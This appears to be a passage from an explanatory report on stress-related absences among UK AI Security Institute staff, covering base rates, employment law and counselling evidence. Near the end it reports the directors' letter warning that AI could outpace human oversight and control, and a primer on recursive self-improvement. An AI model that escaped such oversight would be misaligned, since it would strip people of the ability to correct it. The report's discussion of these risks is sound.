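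There is less evidence about AI safety researchers. In 2026, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the psychology researcher Spencer Greenberg described a survey of 80 people who worked on AI safety, other risks to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, and 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry. Just over half thought their problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

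These numbers are high, but people who are struggling are more likely to answer a survey about it. The sample is also small, so even if it were random, the true rate of burnout could be between about 48% and 70%. Few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most were functioning but found it hard to rest or keep work within limits, so their problems were generally milder than those of someone a doctor has certified as unfit for work.

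In an online discussion of the survey, one reader said that early-career academics report much the same problems. The table shows some of the figures for this comparison.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off, or concern about work–life balance | 68% | 78% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% |
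| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% |
| Considered leaving (or, in Greenberg's survey, cutting back) | 45% | 51% |

The academic figures come from five studies with different questions. In a 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students by the journal *Nature*, 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns. *Nature* also surveyed 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% of whom had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The depression figure is pooled from nine studies of 15,626 PhD students in total and includes only clinically significant symptoms, a stricter test than ticking a box for "hopelessness or depression". The loneliness figure includes only severe cases and comes from 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin during the pandemic, when many people were lonely. The impostor figure is from 302 PhD students in Australia.

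The comparison is too rough to show which group is worse off, but it weakens the idea that safety work is exceptionally harmful. The same reader pointed out that this idea is flattering, because people would rather believe they are suffering from concern for humanity's future than from long hours, perfectionism and competition for status. If these ordinary causes explain most of the stress, the usual remedies for work stress should help.

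Another participant objected that academics have particular reasons to be miserable, including low pay and too few permanent jobs. AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers are just as unhappy, something else must be wrong. The first reader answered that much of the field is insecure too. There are an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in AI safety for 2026, many lasting only a few months, and about 1,100 full-time posts at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The two numbers measure different things, and the count of posts is probably too low, but many people in the field clearly lack stable jobs.

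Job insecurity is a weaker explanation for stress at the Institute, because its staff have civil service terms and valuable skills and so have less reason than doctoral students to worry about their next salary. If they turned out to be as strained as academics, the workload and the test results would be more likely causes. Selection could also contribute, because many of the staff were probably already worried about AI when they joined.

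### How many cases would be normal

A base rate is how common something is in a comparable population. An employer's expected number of cases in a year is its headcount multiplied by the annual rate.

HSE's *Public administration and defence; compulsory social security statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) gives the most relevant rate. On average over the three years to March 2025, about 3.5% of workers in that sector each year had stress, depression or anxiety that they thought their work had caused or made worse, compared with 2.0% across all industries. At that rate, almost nine of 250 staff would be affected each year.

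| Rate | Expected among 100 staff | Expected among 250 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration and defence, 3.5% | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| All industries, 2.0% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Public administration and defence, new cases only, about 1.5% | 1.5 | 3.7 |

The first two rows include people whose illness began in an earlier year. The third is an estimate of the cases that began during the year. It assumes that the proportion of new cases in public administration was the same as in Britain as a whole, where, according to HRreview's *Revealed*, 409,000 of the 964,000 cases in 2024/25 were new.

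More recent figures change the result only slightly. *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the national total fell to 891,000 in 2025/26, and gives a rate of 5,280 per 100,000 for all work-related illness in public administration and defence. If stress still accounts for 63% of that illness, as in the earlier figures, the stress rate is about 3.3%, or eight people out of 250.

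"Multiple employees" could mean as few as three. If the Institute has 250 staff and is typical of its sector, the chance of at least three cases in a year is about 99%, or about 70% counting only new cases. These calculations assume that one person's illness does not affect another's, which may be wrong in a small team where colleagues take on the absent person's work.

A dozen cases would be harder to attribute to chance. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in about one year in six if the count included long-standing illness, but in only about one year in 2,000 if all 12 were new. Because the actual number is unknown, the newspaper's wording fits an ordinary year about as well as an alarming one.

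### Illness, certified leave and who the staff are

HSE's figures come from a household survey that asks people whether they have an illness they blame on their work. Respondents don't need a doctor's opinion and may never have taken a day off. Certified absences should therefore be rarer than the table suggests, so three of them would be somewhat more notable than three people who say they are stressed.

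Absence records are closer to what the newspaper described. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service sickness absence, 2025* (2025) reports that civil servants lost an average of 2.9 working days each to mental ill health in the year to March 2025. At that rate, 250 people would lose 725 days a year. The Cabinet Office counts 225 working days in a full-time year, so about 3.2 of the 250 would be away with mental ill health on a typical working day.

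The civil service figure covers mental ill health from any cause, and the part that people attribute to work is smaller. Ingham gives an average of 20.4 days off for each case of work-related stress, depression or anxiety. If 3.5% of staff are affected, that is about 0.7 days per employee, roughly a quarter of the civil service figure. The two sources count different people in different ways, so the fraction is only a guide. Still, colleagues who assume that the job caused someone's mental illness will often be wrong.

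The next table shows how much this affects the chance that at least three of 250 staff would be away on the same day, if absences were independent.

| Assumption | Average number away | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health from any cause, civil service average | 3.2 | 62% |
| The same, scaled to DSIT's lower overall absence | 2.1 | 35% |
| Work-related stress only | 0.8 | 5% |

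Three people being away at once for any mental health reason would be unremarkable, but it would be fairly unusual if work had caused all three absences. The newspaper's sources blamed work, but they may have been wrong, and nobody has said publicly whether the absences overlapped.

The second row is there because the Institute's normal absence rate is probably well below the civil service average. The Institute is based in London, and most of its technical staff are skilled specialists, many of them young. DSIT lost 5.3 days per person to all sickness, compared with 8.2 across the civil service. In Cabinet Office figures, staff under 30 lost 6.9 days, compared with 10.9 for those over 60, and senior civil servants lost 2.7 days, compared with 11.5 for the most junior grades. London had the lowest rate of any British region, at 6.5 days.

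Absence can be low even when staff are unwell. Senior staff may keep working while ill because nobody else can do their job, and testers with a deadline might do the same. If so, more people may have needed leave than the few who took certified absences.

The 3.5% rate is also too high for a fair comparison in one respect, because public administration and defence includes the armed forces, the courts, public order and prisons. Some of those jobs involve violence or trauma that a software engineer in London does not face. An employer with the same rate as the whole sector is therefore not necessarily a healthy place to work.

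The calculation could also easily miss a bad workplace, even if outsiders knew the exact number of cases in a year. Suppose conditions at the Institute raised the risk of illness by half, about the effect that Rugulies and colleagues found for an imbalance of effort and reward. The expected number of cases among 250 staff would rise from about nine a year to 13. But because of chance variation, an ordinary employer of that size would have six to 12 cases in about three years out of four, and an employer with the higher risk would have 12 or fewer in nearly half of years.

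### Where and when the absences happened

A cluster of absences in one team would be more informative than the total. At the sector's 3.5% rate, the chance of three or more people in a team of eight being ill with work-related stress in the same year is about 1 in 500. If all three absences were on the cyber team in August, for example, it would make sense to look at what happened there in July.

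Some clusters occur by chance, however. If 250 people work in about 31 teams of eight, the chance that at least one team has three cases in a year is about 6%. People notice the unlucky team afterwards and look for a reason, and with so many events in 2026 they would certainly find one. A cluster is much better evidence if somebody predicted it, for example by warning managers in June that a particular team could not keep up.

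The timing of the absences could help separate the possible causes. Absences that began in the weeks after major tests would support the complaint about the schedule. Alarm would better explain absences that began after worrying results that came with no deadline. Neither would explain absences spread evenly over the year in teams that do no testing. The Institute's own records for 2024 and 2025 would make the comparison more convincing, because they would show whether similar staff were ill less often when the models were weaker.

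## How the Institute and the government responded

Neither the Institute nor the government has publicly explained the absences. The Institute replied to the Financial Times, but no other outlet's report found so far quotes the reply, so it is unclear whether the Institute confirmed the absences, disputed their causes or described any help for staff.

No separate statement by the Institute or a minister has come to light. Any such statement would have come from the Cabinet Office, which took over the Institute in July. There is also no sign of a parliamentary question about the staff, or of a comment from the main civil service unions, Prospect, the FDA and PCS. The lack of comment is only weak evidence of anything, since an employer can't discuss its employees' health and has little to gain from drawing attention to the story again.

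On 13 October, three weeks after the article, MPs had one obvious chance to ask about strain among the Institute's staff, when the Institute and senior officials gave evidence to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had spoken first, followed by representatives of four AI companies. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) summarised the session the next day. It covers the whistleblowers' warnings and officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when to act. It does not mention strain among the Institute's staff, though a member may still have raised it at the session.

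In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the Institute's access to talent must be "protected and strengthened". It also said the country would need to retain and constantly refresh its expertise in frontier AI. The committee was concerned with national capability rather than staff health, but an employer that exhausts its specialists will struggle to retain them. The government normally responds to such reports within two months, so a response is due by about 18 January 2027.

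Counselling is the only reported help for staff. No public account mentions shorter hours, fewer tests, more staff or later deadlines. Managers may have made such changes privately, but the counselling is not evidence that they did.

### What the law requires of an employer

British law treats stress much like other hazards at work. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect employees' physical and mental health "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained that phrase in a 1949 case about a coal mine. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and can reject a precaution only if the burden is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Institute would not have to give up urgent tests because they are tiring, but it would need a good reason to refuse an easy precaution, such as guaranteed days off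 after each test.

Regulations from 1999 also require employers to assess what could make people ill, who is most exposed and whether existing precautions are enough, and to review that assessment when the work changes significantly. The July incident and the pause in testing probably changed the work enough to require a review. The Institute has not published a stress risk assessment, but few employers publish theirs.

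Under the regulations, employers should also avoid a risk if they can, tackle any remaining risk at its source, and prefer measures that protect everyone to measures that protect individuals. Counselling can be a valuable way to help individuals, but employers still have a duty to look at the workload.

Enforcement against government is weak. The 1974 Act applies to departments, but HSE can't prosecute the Crown. The most it can do is issue a Crown censure, a formal record that there was enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. HSE generally considers investigating stress only when it seems to affect several staff and somebody has already raised it with the employer. Nothing public suggests HSE has looked into the Institute.

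Employees can also sue for negligence, and the courts have directly considered whether counselling is enough. In 1994 the High Court ruled on the case of John Walker, who managed social workers handling child abuse cases in Northumberland. After a breakdown, Walker returned to the same workload without the extra help the council had promised, and had another. The court held the council liable for the second breakdown because by then the council could foresee the harm.

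In 2002 the Court of Appeal was more favourable to employers, holding that they can usually assume an employee can cope with the normal pressures of the job unless they know of a particular problem. It added that an employer offering confidential counselling, with access to treatment, was unlikely to be in breach of its duty. Five years later it limited the point about counselling in a case brought against the chipmaker Intel by Tracy Daw, a payroll analyst who had repeatedly told managers that she had too much work. Intel had offered counselling, but Daw still won because only her managers could reduce her workload.

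These cases suggest the Institute's legal position depends heavily on what its managers knew. If several testers had gone on leave and blamed the schedule, managers could no longer assume that everyone was coping, and would have to be especially careful with staff returning from leave. If the absences had unrelated private causes, the Institute would bear much less responsibility.

### Adjustments for people with a disability

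The Equality Act 2010 gives stronger rights to employees whose condition counts as a disability. The condition must substantially affect their ability to carry out normal daily activities, and must have lasted 12 months or be likely to. The 12-month requirement is often harder to meet, because "substantial" only means more than minor or trivial. Someone who recovers from exhaustion after six weeks would probably not qualify, but someone with recurring depression might, even if each episode is short.

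An employer that knows about the disability, or ought to, must make reasonable adjustments. For a tester, these might include a gradual return to work, a few months away from pre-release tests, or a move from running evaluations to building software. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on its cost, how much it would help and the employer's resources.

Adjustments for one person can leave the rest of the team with extra work if the list of tests stays the same. The Equality Act protects the disabled employee, so colleagues who are tired but not disabled have to rely on the general duty in the 1974 Act.

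### Support available to civil servants

Occupational health, one of the two main services that departments normally provide, gives medical advice about work. A manager refers the employee, a nurse or doctor assesses them, and the manager receives a report on whether the employee can work and what changes would help. The report can lead to a different workload, but the manager decides whether to follow its advice.

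An employee assistance programme is a confidential helpline that staff can ring without telling their manager. It offers advice on work, money, legal and family problems, and usually a short course of counselling, often about six sessions. The provider tells the employer how many people used the service but not who they were. If the counselling at the Institute came through such a programme, managers may not have known who was receiving it, and so may have had no reason to change their work.

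Sick pay also affects whether staff can afford to take leave. Under terms introduced in 2013, new civil servants start with one month on full pay and one on half pay, rising to five months of each after several years. The Institute has grown so fast that many of its staff must still be on the lower entitlements. Some may have returned to work too soon, although their high salaries make this less likely than in most of the civil service.

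### Does counselling work if the job stays the same?

Counselling helps many people feel better, but the evidence that it gets them back to work is weaker. In 2001, Jac van der Klink and colleagues combined the results of 48 experiments on work stress. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, improved outcomes by 0.68 standard deviations. This moderate effect means the average treated person did better than about three quarters of the untreated group. Changes to the organisation improved outcomes by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

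These results are weak evidence that employers should pay for therapy and leave the job alone, because only five of the 48 experiments tested organisational changes, and such changes are difficult to test fairly. Therapy usually goes to people who want it, whereas a new rota affects everybody, including those who were already well, so its average effect will look small even if it helps the people who were struggling. Managers also often fail to carry out the planned change.

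In 2017, Maria Panagioti and colleagues found the opposite pattern among doctors. Across their 19 pooled studies, programmes aimed at individual doctors reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes by the employer reduced it by 0.45. Many of the employers had simply changed shifts or cut workloads. Doctors are a better comparison for testers than most other workers are, because they are also highly trained and find it hard to leave important work unfinished.

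A Dutch experiment came closest to testing counselling with and without a change to the job. In 2006 Roland Blonk and colleagues reported on 122 self-employed people who were off work with stress-related complaints. One group had a full course of cognitive behavioural therapy, another had a shorter course combined with practical advice on reorganising their work, and a third had neither. The combined group returned to part of their work 17 days sooner than the therapy-only group, and returned fully about 200 days sooner. Therapy alone did little to speed up full return. The benefit would probably be smaller for a civil servant whose deadline is set by others in San Francisco, because self-employed people can rearrange their work without asking anyone.

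Larger reviews have reached similar conclusions. In 2020 Karen Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues reviewed trials of workers with depression and estimated that treatment combined with changes at work saved about 25 days of sick leave, or five working weeks, per person a year compared with usual care. Depression is only one of the conditions that a fit note for "stress" can refer to.

William Fleming's 2024 study compared more than 46,000 British employees and found that those who had used resilience training, relaxation classes or wellbeing apps were generally no better off than colleagues who hadn't. The study is often cited as proof that wellbeing schemes don't work, but it looked at people at one point in time, and unhappy employees may be more likely to sign up, which would hide a benefit. It also provides little evidence about proper therapy for someone who is ill, so it is better evidence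 against offering an app to a whole team than against paying for one person's counselling.

The Institute can't move a company's release date, but it has some influence over how staff work beforehand. In 2001, Frank Bond and David Bunce studied British office workers who had helped reorganise their own jobs to gain more control over them. A year later, these workers had better mental health and less sickness absence than a comparison group, and the added control seemed to explain the improvement. A testing team could, for example, agree in advance which tests to drop if it gets fewer than five days, and stop all other work during a test. Dropping tests would make the findings less thorough, which some testers might find more upsetting than the long hours.

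Counselling may be more useful than job redesign for someone whose main problem is fear of what the models can do, because it can help them sleep and think about other things even if the fear is reasonable.

### Other changes that autumn

No source describes any of the changes at the Institute after the article as a response to it. Most of the evaluations paused after the July incident resumed at the start of October, and recruitment continued. According to the UK government, the July reorganisation of government moved security vetting and the Government Recruitment Service into a new agency. This could speed up or delay the arrival of new testers, depending on how smoothly the transfer goes.

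Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer and as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI, both full-time jobs, and became Vice-Chair. The Cabinet Office cited "personal circumstances" and said Leung would also become a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister, but its announcement did not name a new chief technology officer.

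### The directors' letter to the Prime Minister

Two months after the article, the Institute's leaders made their own worries public in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It is dated 29 November, and the Institute published it the next day at Burnham's request. De Zoete and Burnikell signed it as directors, although Burnikell's earlier title was chief strategy officer.

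The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, also quoted their main conclusion, which was that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

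The directors were particularly concerned about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people still choose the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce better AI. If the process no longer needed people, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this prospect had come much closer in recent months, although the primer says progress could also slow down.

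The Institute warned in its primer that faster development could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to test safety measures. Since its testers do that measuring, the Institute was in effect predicting that their work would become harder to keep up with. If companies used AI to halve the time between models, for example, the same staff would have to test twice as many models a year or do half as much testing on each.

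The letter makes the newspaper's account of alarm at the Institute about the pace of AI more believable. That account came from anonymous sources, and two months later the Institute's directors expressed a similar concern under their own names. But they were more cautious than frightened people usually are, and the quoted passages are about the technology and don't mention sick leave, workload or a need for more staff.

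### Burnham's reply

Burnham responded on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. He repeated the directors' conclusion, said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also wanted the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain leads the group in 2027.

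The compact would rest on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check the developers' work, and the public should benefit. Independent checking is much of what the Institute does. A strong agreement might eventually give it firmer access to models, but Burnham did not propose a minimum testing time or a right to see a model before release.

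The Prime Minister's Office announced that the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not specify the Institute's share or the period the money would cover. A tenth of the total would equal about three quarters of the Institute's present annual budget, but the Institute could also receive very little. Any new funding would take time to help because recruitment was already the bottleneck.

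Burnham did not promise the Institute additional staff or legal powers. He said the government would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and brings data centres under tougher rules. The bill concerns the organisations that hackers attack, and the announcement does not mention any new right for the Institute to test models.

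He did give the Institute more work. It had about two weeks to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, scheduled for mid-December. He also offered its expertise to other governments and its independent evaluations to AI companies. Policy staff may do most of the work on standards, but other governments and companies will mainly want the technical specialists.
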